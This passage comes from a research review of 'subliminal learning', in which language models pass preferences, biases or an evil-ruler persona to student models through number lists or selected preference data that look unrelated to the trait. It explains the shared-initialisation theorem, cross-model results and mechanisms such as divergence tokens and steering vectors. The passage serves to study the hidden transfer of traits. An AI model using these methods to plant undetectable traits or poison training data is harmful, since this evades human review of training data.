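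Controls make it unlikely that the lists contain a hidden clue to the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that other language models could not identify the trait from the lists, whether they judged the data directly or saw examples in a prompt. Shuffling the numbers across the teacher's answers, which keeps every number but destroys their order, sharply reduced the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. The pattern therefore satisfies two parts of the definition for text, because it means nothing to readers and a simple edit removes it. It also steers the student, although "wolf" is not in any sense the correct label for a list of numbers.

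### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that a student can hardly avoid moving towards its teacher if both start from the same weights. The main step is short. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights from the common start by a small amount Δ_T. On some input, J is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

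Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T,

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is therefore

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0.

If the teacher's change was a single gradient step on some task, Δ_T points in the direction that improves performance on that task fastest. The student's step then also improves its performance on the task, or at worst leaves it unchanged to a first approximation. The argument holds for any input and for whichever outputs the student imitates.

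A student that starts from different weights has a different J from the teacher's, and the gap between their outputs mostly reflects their different starting points, so the overlap can be positive or negative. Even with a shared start, the theorem does not give the size of the overlap, and it covers only one step, whereas real training takes thousands.

A small version with MNIST digits shows the same effect in an image classifier. The network has ten outputs, one for each digit, and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits with the first ten. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and is trained only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with 100 random seeds. On average, the students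 classified 55.3% of real digits correctly, although their training included no digits or labels. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Kitkana and Arora then checked whether the alignment in the theorem lasts beyond the first step. The student's gradient and the gradient for classifying digits pointed in slightly similar directions on 78% of steps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit classification, accuracy fell to 10.1%, but the student still matched the spare outputs as well as before. This slight alignment, repeated over many steps, therefore produced almost the whole effect.

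*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains two further observations with a more detailed version of this argument. More spare outputs help because their number limits how many directions in the shared layers can pass information to the student. Noise pictures work better than structured ones because noise activates every part of the network, including the parts that matter for digits. In the paper's experiments, a shared start was necessary.

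### A signal in the data or in the model?

In the image experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, a new network also learned something useful from training data that seemed wrong to people. The theorem on shared starting weights cannot explain this, because the new networks had their own starting weights, and some had a different architecture from the network that produced the perturbations. They also learned something about ordinary photographs, which let them recognise cats and dogs, whereas a student that names wolves has learned about its teacher.

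Subliminal learning fits Wallace's reading of the mislabelled-image experiments better than the original paper's, because Wallace described training on another network's answers as a way of copying that network. In the MNIST version, the student becomes fairly accurate on new digits even though its training pictures are pure noise. Good accuracy on new data therefore proves that the training inputs contained useful features only if the student and the network it learned from started with different initial weights.

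*Beyond Owls* (2026) gives a further reason to think that the data transmit facts about the teacher. In its experiment, a teacher first learned from 50,000 examples to reproduce the outputs of a small random network with 420 parameters. A student then trained on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the student acquired the ability to predict the random network's outputs. The network's mapping from inputs to outputs is arbitrary, so ordinary text cannot contain it as a useful pattern.

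The strongest reason, though, was that transfer seemed to require a shared starting model. A preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, for example. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that a shared starting model is not always necessary. They used small models for which they could vary the starting weights and the order of the training data separately. For each combination, they trained many students with different settings and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among the students that beat every control.

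| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

All these rates are far above chance, so some of the signal crosses between models. But the table overstates cross-model transfer, because the medians in the lower rows include only the small minority of students that beat every control. The strongest cross-model results in the first four rows also often came after long training that damaged the student's general ability to model language. In a second family of models, OLMo, training barely affected that ability, and the median rise was 9.6 points for the same model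 and 2.5 points when both the starting point and the training text differed.

Part of the signal that passes from teacher to student may be very simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then generated new lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. When teacher and student came from the same model, students trained on the new lists still acquired 40–92% of the original preference in three small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models. In Pythia, then, much of the signal lies in number frequencies that anyone could count, although only a model could connect them with an animal. The result differs from the shuffling control in GPT-4.1 nano, perhaps because larger, instruction-tuned models rely more on the order of the numbers.

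### Weak patterns that do transfer

Training data can also have hidden effects when no teacher wrote them. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, started from ordinary preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response. They scored every response r to a prompt p by how much an instruction s, such as "answer in Spanish", changes its probability:

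log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p) ≈ ψ(p, r) · (φ(s) − φ(∅)).

Here ψ turns the prompt and response into a vector, φ does the same for the instruction, and ∅ means no instruction. Under the approximation, an example's connection with the instruction is the overlap between two vectors. For most examples the overlap is close to zero, because they have nothing to do with the instruction.

Aden-Ali and colleagues kept the pairs in which the instruction most favoured the better response over the worse one, and trained a student on them. The student then answered in Spanish, although the data contained no Spanish. The method also made students favour particular animals or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. Each example has a very small effect, but the effects are all in the same direction and add up, like those of the 10,000 weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

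These effects reach students from other model families. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that training on the selected pairs strengthens the trait more than training on randomly chosen ones. This is the language-model result that most resembles the image evidence, because the patterns were already in existing text and different models respond to them in the same way. The resemblance is incomplete, since the patterns predict how a model would behave under an instruction rather than a correct answer. Written responses also have tone, topic and style, so some of the overlap may reflect meanings that a careful reader could learn to notice.

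### What passes from teacher to student

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the model-specific part of the signal in the number experiments. Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed that certain tokens become entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". A teacher that favours owls would then produce "087" more often, and a student that learned to produce "087" would come to favour owls. This is the kind of interference found in superposition, and it occurs in the model's output layer.

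Schrodi and colleagues showed that entangled tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because students still acquire the trait without them. They traced the signal to rare "divergence tokens", positions at which teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Leaving these positions out of the training mostly removes the effect. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* found that both entanglement and divergence tokens played a role when the trait was a preference for a particular answer letter in multiple-choice tests. The bias passed to students in seven of eight models. In Qwen2.5-7B, ignoring the divergence tokens reduced it to a quarter, and entanglement predicted which letters transferred best.

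These explanations locate the signal but do not show how it makes the student like owls in general. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute this to a single direction in the model's activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by a roughly constant vector. This vector makes the model more likely to mention cats and also changes which numbers it produces, for reasons specific to that model. Filtering removes mentions of cats from the data but leaves the changed numbers. A student with the same weights can reproduce those numbers most easily by learning the same vector, which also makes it like cats.

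Their interventions support this. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, students acquired almost none of the trait. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned vector removed more than half of the effect. Students also learned vectors the researchers had chosen at random, but these changed no recognisable trait. A vector taken from OLMo made Qwen's number lists harder to predict, as expected if the link between cats and numbers differs from model to model.

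Hadley and Gultepe tested whether that link is meaningful or accidental. The link would be meaningful if, for example, a cat-loving model wrote more nines because cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the signal, random noise in the model's weights should drown it out. Instead, adding the same noise to teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama 3.1. This is good evidence that accidental connections can carry the signal, though it does not show that they carry all of it. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with Pythia models, transfer stayed weak for much of the original training and then rose sharply, even though teachers could acquire the preference early. So transfer also depends on something the models learn later, not only on accidents of initialisation.

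Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues on one point, but their findings conflict less than they seem to because they used different comparison vectors. Hadley and Gultepe found that a student's activations resembled the vector for an animal only if the teacher had received that vector directly, not if it had received a written instruction. They derived their comparison vector from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", whereas Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the instruction itself. However, Hadley and Gultepe also failed to reproduce the effect of written instructions by training a single vector.

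The effect is also sensitive to details unrelated to animals. Nief and colleagues found that student models that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers mentioned them in only 12.9% when the researchers left out the standard opening instruction used in training. The effect was strongest at middle settings of LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction of limited rank, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. However, Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights of a small Pythia model. The best learning rate also depends on the rank, and higher ranks need more data, so there isn't enough evidence to call the effect an artefact of LoRA.

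### Counterparts of the image experiments

Optimised prompts transfer between language models, as adversarial examples do between image classifiers, but recognisable words probably account for much of this. The readable fragments and strange tokens in these garbled prompts favour the same answer, so their effects are harder to separate than those of a visible object and a perturbation that favour different classes.

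None of this work includes a text version of the fixed-target experiment, the best evidence for non-robust features in images. Researchers could alter a few tokens in each film review so that one model misjudges it, relabel the review with that wrong verdict, and train a second model with a different architecture and starting point on the relabeled reviews. The words a reader notices in each review would then contradict its new label. If the second model still judged ordinary reviews correctly, it must have learned from patterns that readers overlook. Subliminal learning does not replace this test, because the trait a model picks up from its teacher is not a correct answer to a task.

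These studies also did not check whether the strange tokens in optimised prompts predict anything in ordinary text. They did not search for strings that affect one model but not similar models, the way Nakkiran did with images, or measure whether a language model that ignored such patterns would become less accurate. For images, that loss of accuracy is one of the main signs that fragile patterns are useful.
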